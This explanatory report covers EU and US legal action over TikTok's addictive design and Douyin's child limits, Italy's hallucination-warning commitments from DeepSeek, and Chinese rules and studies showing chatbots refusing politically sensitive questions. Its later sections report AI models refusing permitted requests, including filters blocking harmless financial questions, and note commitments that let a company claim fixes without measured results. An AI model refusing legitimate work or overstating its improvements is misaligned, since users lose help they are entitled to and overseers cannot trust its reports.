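The third finding, published on 6 November, concerns the For You feed. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed shows. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, this can harm users' mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

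Investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, officials said in a briefing covered by *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). One "what I eat in a day" video, for example, may be harmless, but the officials were worried about chains of hundreds or thousands. The Commission obtained internal documents and studied about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers.

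TikTok already has tools to break up such chains. Its "dispersion" models are meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may become a problem when repeated. Users can also refresh the feed, which makes TikTok treat them as new users, or mark a video "not interested". The Commission considers dispersion ineffective. It also found that refreshing helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Refreshing probably wears off because the system immediately starts learning from the user's behaviour again.

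TikTok acknowledges in its 2025 risk assessment that repeated viewing can harm people even if each video is within the rules. Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the company rated this danger as part of a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. TikTok rated the category as a whole medium-high risk before its safeguards and medium risk after them.

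To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove, so, as Isola points out, the removal figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also doesn't specify in the assessment how much repetition it tolerates.

The Commission wants recommendations to follow what users explicitly say they want, rather than signals such as how long they watch. Someone who lingers on a distressing video would then not automatically be shown more like it, though a teenager who asks for dieting videos would presumably still get them.

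A TikTok representative called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented the platform's architecture, according to Dittmer's *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026).

### Has TikTok or Douyin already run these changes?

ByteDance has run a youth mode on Douyin that enforces a daily limit and closes at night, which is stricter than the breaks the European Commission has in mind for TikTok. But children in that mode can still swipe from one video to the next, so it is not a precedent for removing infinite scroll.

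TikTok's own existing restrictions are the best precedent for the July changes. It already keeps the videos of under-16s out of the For You feed, and extending that to 16- and 17-year-olds seems to require little more than changing the age threshold. TikTok also already locks some settings. According to its page on teenagers, under-16s cannot allow others to download their videos or let everyone comment, even with a public account.

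The November request has the weakest precedent. TikTok's European feed without profiling doesn't use watch time, as the Commission would like, but it doesn't use people's stated interests either. It shows them whatever is popular. Neither this feed nor Douyin's youth mode is an example of a feed that gives users what they ask for without learning from their behaviour.

The Commission doesn't mention Douyin in its published summaries of the three findings. It relies on TikTok's internal documents and risk assessments, scientific research and interviews with experts. This is probably the better strategy, because Douyin would help rebut a claim that time limits are impossible to build, and TikTok doesn't make that claim in its public replies. It disputes the Commission's description of the app instead. Douyin also doesn't provide the evidence of effectiveness that Article 35 requires, since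 nobody has properly measured how many children get around its limits.

### How good is the Commission's evidence?

The Commission seems to have a stronger case against TikTok's risk assessments than for requiring a redesign. To show that an assessment was inadequate, it needs to identify what TikTok should have examined but didn't, and Isola's reading of the 2025 report suggests that TikTok left out a lot. Requiring a new recommendation system is a larger step, and the Commission would need evidence that the present safeguards fail and that the burden of the change is proportionate.

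Outsiders can't check much of that evidence. Officials told reporters that they had to keep their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them. TikTok can inspect the file, but independent researchers can't repeat the tests. An analysis of 20,000 videos may also show that the feed can produce long runs of gloomy material without showing how many real users get them. Amnesty International's tests, which Dittmer cites, have the same limitation. In those tests, a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some with suicidal ideation, in less than an hour.

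Showing that exposure causes harm is even harder. The Commission itself wrote in February that the design "may" lead to compulsive behaviour. Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers are now testing whether "addictive" is the right term.

McNeil reports a Commission estimate that most of TikTok's 170 million EU users are children. At least one of these figures is wrong, because together they imply more than 85 million child users, and the EU has only about 80 million people under 18. The same report gives a more plausible estimate that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app.

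TikTok may have better evidence than the regulator does. According to Martin, an internal review that Bloomberg obtained described a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone doesn't show what the safeguard would have done. Comparing the control group with other users could show how far the safeguard changed what people watched, information that Isola found missing from the public risk assessment.

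### What the Commission can still do

In mid-November 2026 all three findings were still preliminary, and TikTok had yet to reply formally to the latest. After a company replies in writing, the Commission consults a board of national regulators and can then drop the case, accept commitments from the company or decide that it has broken the law. If the Commission decides that it has, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and add periodic payments if the company still doesn't comply. The Commission has no deadline for deciding, and TikTok could challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

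Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. Actual fines may be far smaller. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaching the DSA's transparency rules, according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

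TikTok has settled two cases so far. One was the TikTok Lite case, and the other was a dispute about its public database of adverts, which it closed in December 2025 by offering commitments, seven months after the preliminary finding that eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* describes. Neither settlement affected how the main app holds people's attention, which is the subject of the new cases. A Commission official described the November one as "addressing a business model". TikTok could probably settle the July case in a similar way, since that would mostly involve changing settings, but it has much more to lose from the other two.

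Some critics think the procedure is too slow. Dittmer argues that the DSA relies on the platforms' own reports and leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. She wants binding design rules, such as feeds built on users' stated preferences and an end to infinite scroll and autoplay, and she wants companies to have to prove that they comply. 5Rights' *TikTok preliminarily found in breach of the DSA* goes further, proposing that products children are likely to use be certified before they reach the market.

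Fixed rules would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether an app scrolls endlessly. But they would also commit every platform to remedies whose effects nobody has measured at scale, so it would make sense to require trials too. The EU is already moving toward fixed rules. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from choosing what to show children based on engagement signals alone. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. According to Isola, a planned Digital Fairness Act may also require controls for turning off autoplay and infinite scroll.

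Any redesign could apply only in the EU. SpaceDaily reported that Virkkunen told reporters in February that TikTok had to change its design "in Europe". TikTok declined to tell Stokel-Walker whether it would split the product further. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies at Curtin University, told him that quite different versions were almost inevitable and that the American one was already nearly a separate product. Isola was less sure that Europe would get its own TikTok, partly because American states were suing the company over the same design.

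## Douyin as evidence in American lawsuits against TikTok

Several American states have cited Douyin in their lawsuits against TikTok, which the European Commission did not do in its published case. The states allege that ByteDance gives Chinese children protections that it withholds from American children. No American court appears to have relied on that comparison yet.

More than a dozen state attorneys general have sued TikTok under their states' consumer protection laws, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's note *TikTok's new domestic owners still face an array of state consumer protection* (2025). North Carolina's lawsuit shows that a foreign version of an app can help such a case but still leaves much to prove.

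### What the states allege

Josh Stein, then North Carolina's attorney general, sued seven TikTok and ByteDance companies on 8 October 2024. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* says the companies are "not so callous toward the children in every country". It alleges that ByteDance put "true limits" on the time children spend on Douyin but chose to hook American children.

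The state cites Douyin's 40-minute limit for some minors and its closure outside certain daytime hours in a passage on safety measures that the companies allegedly rejected or delayed. It adds that Douyin may make people who have spent too long on the app wait five seconds between videos. The companies allegedly made a "conscious decision" not to do the same for young Americans.

Just before that allegation, the state writes that internal documents show the companies "know full well that Douyin's restrictions", but the public copy omits the rest of the sentence. The documents would provide evidence of effectiveness that outside researchers don't have if they record that the restrictions reduced children's use or improved their sleep, but would add little if they only describe the restrictions.

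North Carolina also objects to how TikTok advertised its own limit. TikTok told Congress and newspaper readers that teenagers automatically get a 60-minute screen-time limit, but according to the state, the passcode for continuing past it is preset to 1234, and TikTok tells teenagers the code. Douyin could also support this objection, since a company that runs a compulsory limit in one country presumably knows how it differs from a prompt that users can bypass.

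Other states make the comparison more briefly. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2025) calls ByteDance's conduct hypocritical and adds that the company bars under-18s in China from live content. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief, Civil Penalties, and Other Statutory Relief* (2026), filed in June, alleges that ByteDance offers a less harmful version of TikTok "outside the United States" and could take similar measures for Americans. That description is too broad, because teenagers in Europe get the same 60-minute prompt as Americans. For time limits, the comparison depends on China.

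Florida's defendants include the joint venture that took over the American app in January 2026 and has never run Douyin. The state argues that the venture continues the same business with largely the same employees. If a court disagreed, Douyin would still be evidence that the safeguard can be built, but the charge of hypocrisy against the venture would be much weaker, because the venture would not be responsible for how ByteDance treats Chinese children.

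### The "golden audience" remark

North Carolina quotes an executive who called American teenagers a "golden audience". The executive said Chinese teenagers were "super busy in school studying for tests" and didn't have time for social media apps.

To the state, the remark suggests that the company had a motive for not limiting American teenagers' time on the app, because it valued them for their free time.

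But the remark also suggests that ByteDance loses less from a time limit in China. A 40-minute limit removes 10 minutes of viewing for a child who would otherwise have watched for 50, and 70 minutes for one who would have watched for 110. If Chinese children really had so little free time, ByteDance could lose little by locking them out and still expect to lose a lot by doing the same in the United States. TikTok might not want to tell a jury that its business depends on children's long sessions. Even so, the state can't use the remark to show that ByteDance wanted American teenagers' time and also treat Douyin as proof that ByteDance would lose little by limiting it.

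The "golden audience" remark also predates Douyin. Florida and the Nebraska Attorney General's Office trace the phrase to a *New York Times* article by Paul Mozur from 9 August 2016, and ByteDance released Douyin the following month. ByteDance didn't buy Musical.ly, the lip-syncing app that gave it a large American teenage audience, until December 2017, and Douyin got its first optional controls for children in 2018. The executive therefore can't have been explaining a decision to withhold Douyin's limits from Americans. The claim about Chinese teenagers is also doubtful for later years, since by 2019 China's internet regulator was worried enough about short videos to demand anti-addiction systems.

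North Carolina has more direct evidence of motive. *You never want to leave* (Duffy, 2025) describes a video, unsealed in the state's case in August 2025, in which current and former employees raise concerns about the algorithm's effect on teenagers. In the video, TikTok executive Brett Peters mentions the company's "lofty goals of getting people to be on the app longer". A TikTok spokesperson called the video a "shameful attempt to distort an open internal conversation" about making the platform safer, according to ABC17 News.

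### Unfair practices and defective designs

North Carolina's only claim is under its statute against unfair or deceptive trade practices. A practice can be unfair under the standard Judge Adam Conrad applied if it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous, or substantially injurious" (Carolina Journal's *Business judge will not throw out NC suit against TikTok*). In Kentucky's case, Judge Kathryn Gabhart looked for a substantial injury, no benefits that outweighed it, and an effect on consumers.

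A state can meet either test without pointing to a safer version of the product. Douyin might help show that the injury was avoidable or that ByteDance understood the danger. But the practices North Carolina lists as unlawful all concern TikTok's own design and statements, and failing to match Douyin isn't among them.

A safer version of a product has a more formal role in product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out an influential test in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under this test, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The Restatement isn't itself law, and some states use other tests.

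This test matters most to people who sue over their own injuries. A federal appeals court turned away an appeal by Meta and TikTok in August 2026, allowing thousands of lawsuits over addictive social media to go ahead, according to WCBI's *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules* (2026). Plaintiffs in product liability cases may first have to persuade the court that an app, or a feature of one, counts as a product.

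Suppose a 15-year-old American watches TikTok for three hours a night, develops insomnia and sues, citing Douyin as the alternative design. Douyin is good evidence that ByteDance could build a lock, but she would still have a lot to prove.

The plaintiff would have to show that the alternative design would have helped her. Douyin's automatic lock covers only children under 14, so she would be proposing a new version for older teenagers. TikTok could argue that she would have given a false age or moved to another app, and that her insomnia had other causes. The alternative must also have been available when TikTok supplied the product. That would be difficult to show if her injury dated from 2019, when Douyin's limits applied only if a parent switched them on.

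The court would then weigh the benefits of a lock against its drawbacks, including the loss to teenagers who use the app without harm. If the plaintiff also proposed Douyin's real-name registration, the drawbacks would include identity checks on adults.

TikTok's own features would probably make a better comparison than Douyin. TikTok requires a parent's passcode for under-13s, and the plaintiff could propose extending that requirement to her own age group. She would be comparing two settings of one app in one country, so the jury would not need to hear about China.

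### Chinese rules before an American jury

American judges often don't let juries hear about foreign safety standards, because American law governs the case and jurors might defer to a foreign regulator without knowing why it made its rule. Under the federal rules of evidence, which many states follow closely, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. In *Deviner v. Electrolux Motor* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of Swedish chainsaw requirements from a lawsuit against a Swedish manufacturer.

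Judges don't always exclude foreign regulatory material. Some have admitted it for a narrower purpose, such as showing that a manufacturer knew about a danger. A plaintiff would therefore do better to present Douyin's lock as something ByteDance built than as something China required. Chinese law doesn't appear to have required an automatic lock when ByteDance introduced one, which gives this argument some support.

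TikTok could reply that ByteDance acted under pressure from Chinese regulators, and the jury would then hear about Chinese regulation anyway. A judge might decide that the Douyin evidence didn't justify this digression, especially if TikTok conceded that it could build a lock. That concession would do little harm to TikTok's case, and plaintiffs would no longer need Douyin for its strongest use, which is to show that a lock is feasible.

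### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. TikTok's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), filed in North Carolina, argues that the features the state attacks are just ways the app selects, organises and presents users' videos. Under this argument, Section 230 bars a claim about infinite scroll because the claim treats TikTok as a publisher.

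Courts disagree about what counts as publishing. In 2023 a federal court in California considered social media companies' alleged failures one by one, including failures to provide protections similar to Douyin's. The table uses the summary of that ruling in the Minnesota decision, the Hennepin County District Court's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

| Douyin's protection | Closest failure considered in 2023 | Did Section 230 bar the claim? |
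|---|---|---|
| Closure from 10 pm to 6 am | No blocks at certain times of day | Yes |
| Real-name registration | No robust age verification | No |
| Limits set with a parent's password | No effective parental controls | No |
| Compulsory 40-minute limit | No option for users to limit their own time | No, but an option is not a lock |

If other courts followed this approach, a plaintiff could fault TikTok for weak age checks and parental controls but not for staying open at night. It is less clear whether a plaintiff could fault it for lacking a compulsory daily limit. Such a limit applies to the account rather than any particular video, as an age check does, but it would also stop the platform from showing videos at all, as a night closure would.

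Minnesota's judge, Rachna Sullivan, let all of the state's claims proceed rather than dividing them in this way. She found that they concerned harm from the app's design, whatever the videos contained. The Nevada Supreme Court had reached a similar result in November 2025. An Oregon court reached the opposite result in June 2025, apparently because it understood the state to be blaming TikTok for amplifying other people's content. Sullivan considered that ruling TikTok's strongest support, but it did not persuade her.

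TikTok's free speech defence relies largely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court treated some choices about what to include in a feed as protected expression. Sullivan held that the addictive features were conduct rather than speech. Kentucky's Judge Gabhart was more cautious in the Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), accepting that selecting videos by algorithm can involve expression but leaving open whether the evidence would show that the state was intruding on it.

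That caution seems justified for a lock like Douyin's. An order to stop sending notifications at night would leave every video available, whereas a lock would prevent a child from watching any lawful video after the time limit. TikTok also cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. This defence is weaker against the deception claims, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. A state could therefore win a claim that TikTok described its 60-minute limit misleadingly without obtaining a stricter limit.

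### Jurisdiction and the rulings so far

Judge Conrad refused to dismiss North Carolina's case in August 2025. In the passages that Carolina Journal quotes, he relied on the allegations that TikTok's design exploited children's immaturity and that ByteDance knew addiction would harm them. TikTok appealed to the state's supreme court, contesting the state courts' authority over the company.

TikTok's lawyer told the justices on 9 September 2026 that the app is a single nationwide service, "tailored to the users, not to the state" (ABC11's *North Carolina Supreme Court hears arguments in TikTok lawsuit* (2026)). He argued that the state should sue in California, where TikTok has its headquarters (News From The States' *NC Supreme Court weighs whether state can pursue TikTok lawsuit*). North Carolina replied that TikTok makes contracts with millions of state residents and targets advertising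 to them by location. Conrad had accepted a similar argument, describing a "two-way exchange of information across state borders on a massive scale". The justices had apparently not ruled by early December.

Other courts have mostly rejected TikTok's position. In January 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court held that the argument fails when a company "actively cultivates and monetizes a relationship with a state's residents" (Bloomberg Government's *TikTok's Iowa Contacts Let State Maintain Suit Over Kids' Safety* (2026)). Gabhart agreed on 20 February, noting the allegation that advertisers can target particular Kentucky counties. Sullivan followed in March. Minnesota had alleged that 517,303 children there used the app in 2022, and that a 2019 Facebook campaign showed Minnesotans TikTok adverts about 1.5 million times.

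The allegations about location also suggest that TikTok could vary its defaults within the United States. If it can aim an advert at one county, it can probably apply a time limit in one state, although it would misplace some visitors and people near the border. A state that won an order against TikTok might therefore get its own regional version while teenagers elsewhere kept the existing prompt.

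Neither Gabhart nor Sullivan mentions Douyin, but that doesn't mean they rejected the comparison. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim, so they didn't need to decide why ByteDance treated the two countries differently or whether Douyin's limits work. A court would be more likely to face those questions when deciding what evidence a jury may hear, or what changes to order if a state wins. A settlement before then would leave them unanswered.

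## DeepSeek: Italian warnings and Chinese content rules

ByteDance can follow Chinese rules in Douyin without changing TikTok, but DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, offers largely the same chatbot in every country it serves. Italy has required the company to warn users more clearly about the chatbot's mistakes, and China requires public chatbots to refuse certain questions. DeepSeek could meet most of the Italian requirement by adding a few lines of text to its website. It seems to have met the Chinese requirement partly by training the model to refuse such questions, so users outside China encounter the refusals too.

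### The Italian complaint

AI models sometimes "hallucinate", meaning they give users inaccurate, misleading or invented information. On 2 April 2025 the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, opened a case against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough about this risk. The AGCM's decision (2025) describes two notices that DeepSeek already displayed. One, below the text box, read "Generated by AI, for reference only" and stayed in English even when someone in Italy typed a question in Italian. The other was nearly identical and appeared inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.

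DeepSeek has no offices outside China, and the AGCM had trouble reaching it. According to DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the company's formal offer of commitments, the AGCM tried to notify it of the case in April, got no reply and published the notice in its bulletin in June. DeepSeek asked to see the file in August and proposed its first commitments on 15 September. It attended a hearing the next day and submitted revisions on 22 September and 21 November. On 16 December the AGCM made the commitments binding and closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law.

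The case mainly concerned the website, because DeepSeek had withdrawn its app from Italian stores at the end of January 2025. Around the same time, the data protection authority, which had acted against ChatGPT in 2023, issued an order objecting to, among other things, the storage of users' data in China (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

DeepSeek argued that its existing notices were sufficient and that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. It also said it was already reducing them by training on several datasets and letting the model consult outside sources before answering.

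### What DeepSeek promised

The most visible commitment is a permanent warning in Italian below the text box. It tells users that answers may contain inaccuracies and that they should "always" check them, and it links to the terms of use. The AGCM considered this wording clearer than "for reference only", and singled out the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies. DeepSeek also promised a similar warning on the sign-up page.

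| Commitment | What triggers it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning below the text box | A prompt in Italian | Yes |
| Extra warning in answers on law, medicine or finance | A prompt in Italian on such a subject | Yes, though DeepSeek decides which questions count |
| Terms of use in Italian | An Italian network address | Yes |
| Staff workshops on Italian consumer law | None | Only through DeepSeek's own report |
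| Technical work to reduce hallucinations | None | Hardly, because DeepSeek set no target |

DeepSeek specified that the warnings in the chat follow the language of the prompt, wherever the user is. Someone typing in Italian in Buenos Aires should therefore get the Italian warning, and someone typing in German in Rome should not. Only the terms of use depend on the network address. A VPN does not affect the warning, which users have little reason to avoid anyway.

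The French company Mistral, which the AGCM investigated over the same issue, instead shows the Italian warning when the user has set the browser or app to Italian. Mistral AI's *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni* explains that the company didn't use the language of the prompt because it wanted to process as little data as possible and because the interface would keep changing for people who write in several languages. Users with an English browser get the warning in English, so Mistral seems to have translated a general warning instead of adding one only for Italians. The company promised to update its website within a day of the authority's approval and its app within a week, which suggests that a warning takes little work.

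DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations is much harder to assess. The company listed errors in search, rewriting text, legal matters and the model's behaviour, and said it would filter out unreliable data before training. It would then refine the model with specially written questions and answers and with reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and penalises hallucinations. Once in use, the chatbot would look up current information and prioritise authoritative sources, though DeepSeek didn't specify which sources it considers authoritative.

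DeepSeek did not commit to a particular error rate or to a test that would measure one. It also said it had already taken several of the steps, including the questions and answers, the scoring model and the search function. The company could therefore report that it had carried out the whole programme even if the chatbot made as many mistakes as before.

Fang Liang, of the consultancy Concordia AI, likewise said in The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* that the changes to the interface and terms were "relatively easy to implement", while the technical improvements were "harder to guarantee". The AGCM accepted that nobody can yet eliminate hallucinations. It praised the technical work but considered the warnings and translations enough to resolve its complaint.

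DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments and 120 days from notification of the decision to report on them. If it fails to comply, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and for repeated failures it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. The AGCM can also reopen the case. These penalties are easier to enforce for the warnings than for the technical work, since an inspector can easily document a missing warning but would struggle to prove that DeepSeek had not tried hard enough to reduce errors.

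By 30 April 2026, DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI had added permanent warnings in Italian, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026). Nova AI, which gives users access to several chatbots through one interface, also agreed to explain that it doesn't combine or process their answers. Only DeepSeek promised to invest in reducing hallucinations.

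DeepSeek may face further demands under European law. Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, thinks the chatbot works as a search engine and falls under the Digital Services Act. The competition authority, AGCM, disagreed, partly because users have to switch the search function on. The AGCM also typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned links to a Dalida song, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCom has reserved the right to act anyway.

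### What users outside Italy see

According to the AGCM, the Italian version of DeepSeek's website was the first customised for a particular country. In January 2026 the *South China Morning Post* compared the site's Italian and English settings and found that the warning below the text box was longer in Italian.

Users elsewhere can find most of the same information if they look for it. DeepSeek's English *Terms of Use* (2026), updated in March, warn that answers may contain errors or omissions and that nobody should treat them as professional advice. They also say that inaccuracy is common across the industry and that the company cannot entirely avoid it. The terms allow features to vary between jurisdictions. Italians mainly gained a clear warning in their own language, in a place where they would see it.

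DeepSeek could easily show everyone the longer warning. People might use the chatbot a little less if the warning made them trust it less, but DeepSeek accepted that risk in Italy, and Mistral displays a similar warning in English. The most likely reason DeepSeek limited the longer warning to Italy is that no regulator elsewhere had asked for it.

It is also unclear whether the warning does much good. The AGCM judged the warning's wording, colour and type size, but didn't test whether Italians checked more answers after seeing it. A line of text is even easier to ignore than TikTok's time prompt, which barely changed how long teenagers watched.

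Of DeepSeek's commitments to the Italian regulator, the technical work is the most likely to help people outside Italy, but it is also the hardest to enforce. If DeepSeek trains a more accurate model and uses it for everyone, people in Brazil or Kenya will benefit too.

### What China requires of a public chatbot

China's main rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The rules therefore don't cover an assistant that a bank builds only for its own staff, or an experimental model that a laboratory doesn't release.

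Chinese rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the country's image. The rules also include more familiar protections for users, requiring providers to respect people's privacy and reputation and to take steps to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate.

A service "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must also undergo a security assessment and file information about its algorithms (Library of Congress, 2023). By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration required before public launch, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

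*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, sets tests for these duties. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is meant to support registration. DeepSeek helped draft it. Under the standard's reference method, a provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors then draw at least 300 from each set. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

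The questions to refuse cover 17 kinds of risk. Nine concern discrimination, for example by sex, age or religion. The other eight are classed as violations of socialist values, which include terrorism and pornography as well as incitement to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the national image.

The questions a chatbot is required to answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics. A separate test requires at least 90% of sampled responses to be free of all 31 risks in the standard's full list, which also covers problems such as breaches of privacy and copyright. A model does best on these tests by refusing the most sensitive questions and giving acceptable answers to the rest. Refusal rates measure only part of the tests' effect, because an answer that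 repeats the official position doesn't count as a refusal.

Two other details of the standard help explain why the restrictions reach foreigners. The test questions must cover every language the service supports, so a model that refused in Chinese but answered in English could fail. The standard also defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so a provider can't rely only on a filter that removes forbidden answers afterwards. The standard suggests further training as one way to make the model safer, but it also calls for filters, including a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

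In an introduction to the standard's English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry. The standard's thresholds can't explain the behaviour of DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released in January 2025, months before the government issued the standard, but the 2023 rules already applied.

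### How often the models refuse

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, including DeepSeek and three others from China. The questions drew on events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. CEIAS reports refusal rates of 30 to 60% for the Chinese models and 0 to 3% for the Western ones. The difference shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply more cautious in general. However, the paper's supporting information dates the questions to June 2023, and several of the models are now old.

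Later models still refuse many requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026) compares explicit refusals in English on Chinese and foreign subjects.

| Model | Company | Refusals on Chinese subjects | Refusals on foreign subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | 70.8% | 12.5% |

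The refusal rates depend heavily on how provocative the questions are, so the comparison within each row is more informative. DeepSeek's model refused about eight times as often when the subject was China. General caution about politics can't explain that difference, although it may explain much of Doubao's behaviour.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) provides similar evidence. It tests whether models will help with the kinds of claims that influence campaigns spread, and includes harmless claims for comparison. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, many of which appear in mainstream Western reporting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China (83%) than when they were harmless (70%).

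The user's language also affects how often models refuse. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures in several languages and found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic. The Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. But some of the refusals the study counted came from models that lacked information about the person, so a refusal isn't always censorship.

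Changing the user's location seems to make little difference. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers set their accounts to New York and questioned three Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese. All three followed Beijing's official positions. The test doesn't show whether the chatbots would have answered differently in English, but the refusals in the table above were in English.

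A model may also repeat an official position because of its training data, without the company having decided that it should. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that examined Chinese-language documents in a widely used training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. Their Western developers presumably didn't intend this. DeepSeek's refusals are harder to explain this way, because learning from propaganda would make a model repeat it rather than decline to discuss the subject.

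### Filters around the model and refusals inside it

Users can't easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from software around it. In DeepSeek's official app, filters monitor questions and answers and may interrupt or overwrite a response on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

Filters can block questions that have nothing to do with politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on company reports. DeepSeek's own service blocked the same five questions for three of its models, returning the error "Content Exists Risk". The questions were about the finances of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

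Moonshot's service refused 20 questions put to Kimi K2.6, including six about Nintendo, a Japanese games company whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Kimi answered all 20 when asked through another provider. This is strong evidence that the refusals came from a filter on Moonshot's service rather than from the model, and it means that a refusal rate applies only to the service where it was measured. *InfoOps Bench* also found a filter on Moonshot's service, which blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before the newer Kimi K3 could respond.

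DeepSeek releases its main models with open weights, so researchers can also test them without the company's filters. The most extensive evidence comes from *R1dacted* (2025), which collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. The refusals occur across languages and in smaller models trained on R1's output (as summarized in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026), which a filter on DeepSeek's servers couldn't cause.

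The researchers also gave the 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13% of them. The choice of prompts exaggerates the gap between the models, because it leaves out any that only V3 would censor. Even so, the two closely related models behaved very differently, which suggests that DeepSeek can use training to considerably change how much its models censor.

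*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a recurring pattern of internal activity, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) reports that some Chinese models still followed Beijing's political line after Japanese companies had retrained them for the Japanese market.

One result, however, suggests that R1's refusals are not entirely in its parameters. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 100 China-sensitive questions and measured how far each model's answers differed from those of a mostly Western comparison group. R1 stood out in all ten categories, but the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not.

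Amazon may have run the model with different instructions or settings. The measure also captures any unusual answer, so it isn't directly comparable with a count of refusals. *R1dacted* used far more prompts, and the Japanese models support its conclusion, so training probably explains a large part of R1's refusals. Judging by Amazon's copy, though, the way a company runs the model may still hide or weaken those refusals.

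### Why the refusals travel and the warning doesn't

DeepSeek can show the Italian warning in one conversation and omit it from the next because the warning is part of the web page. It could vary a filter by country in the same way. But a refusal trained into the parameters is in every copy of the model, and somebody who downloads R1 in Milan gets the same file as somebody in Shanghai.

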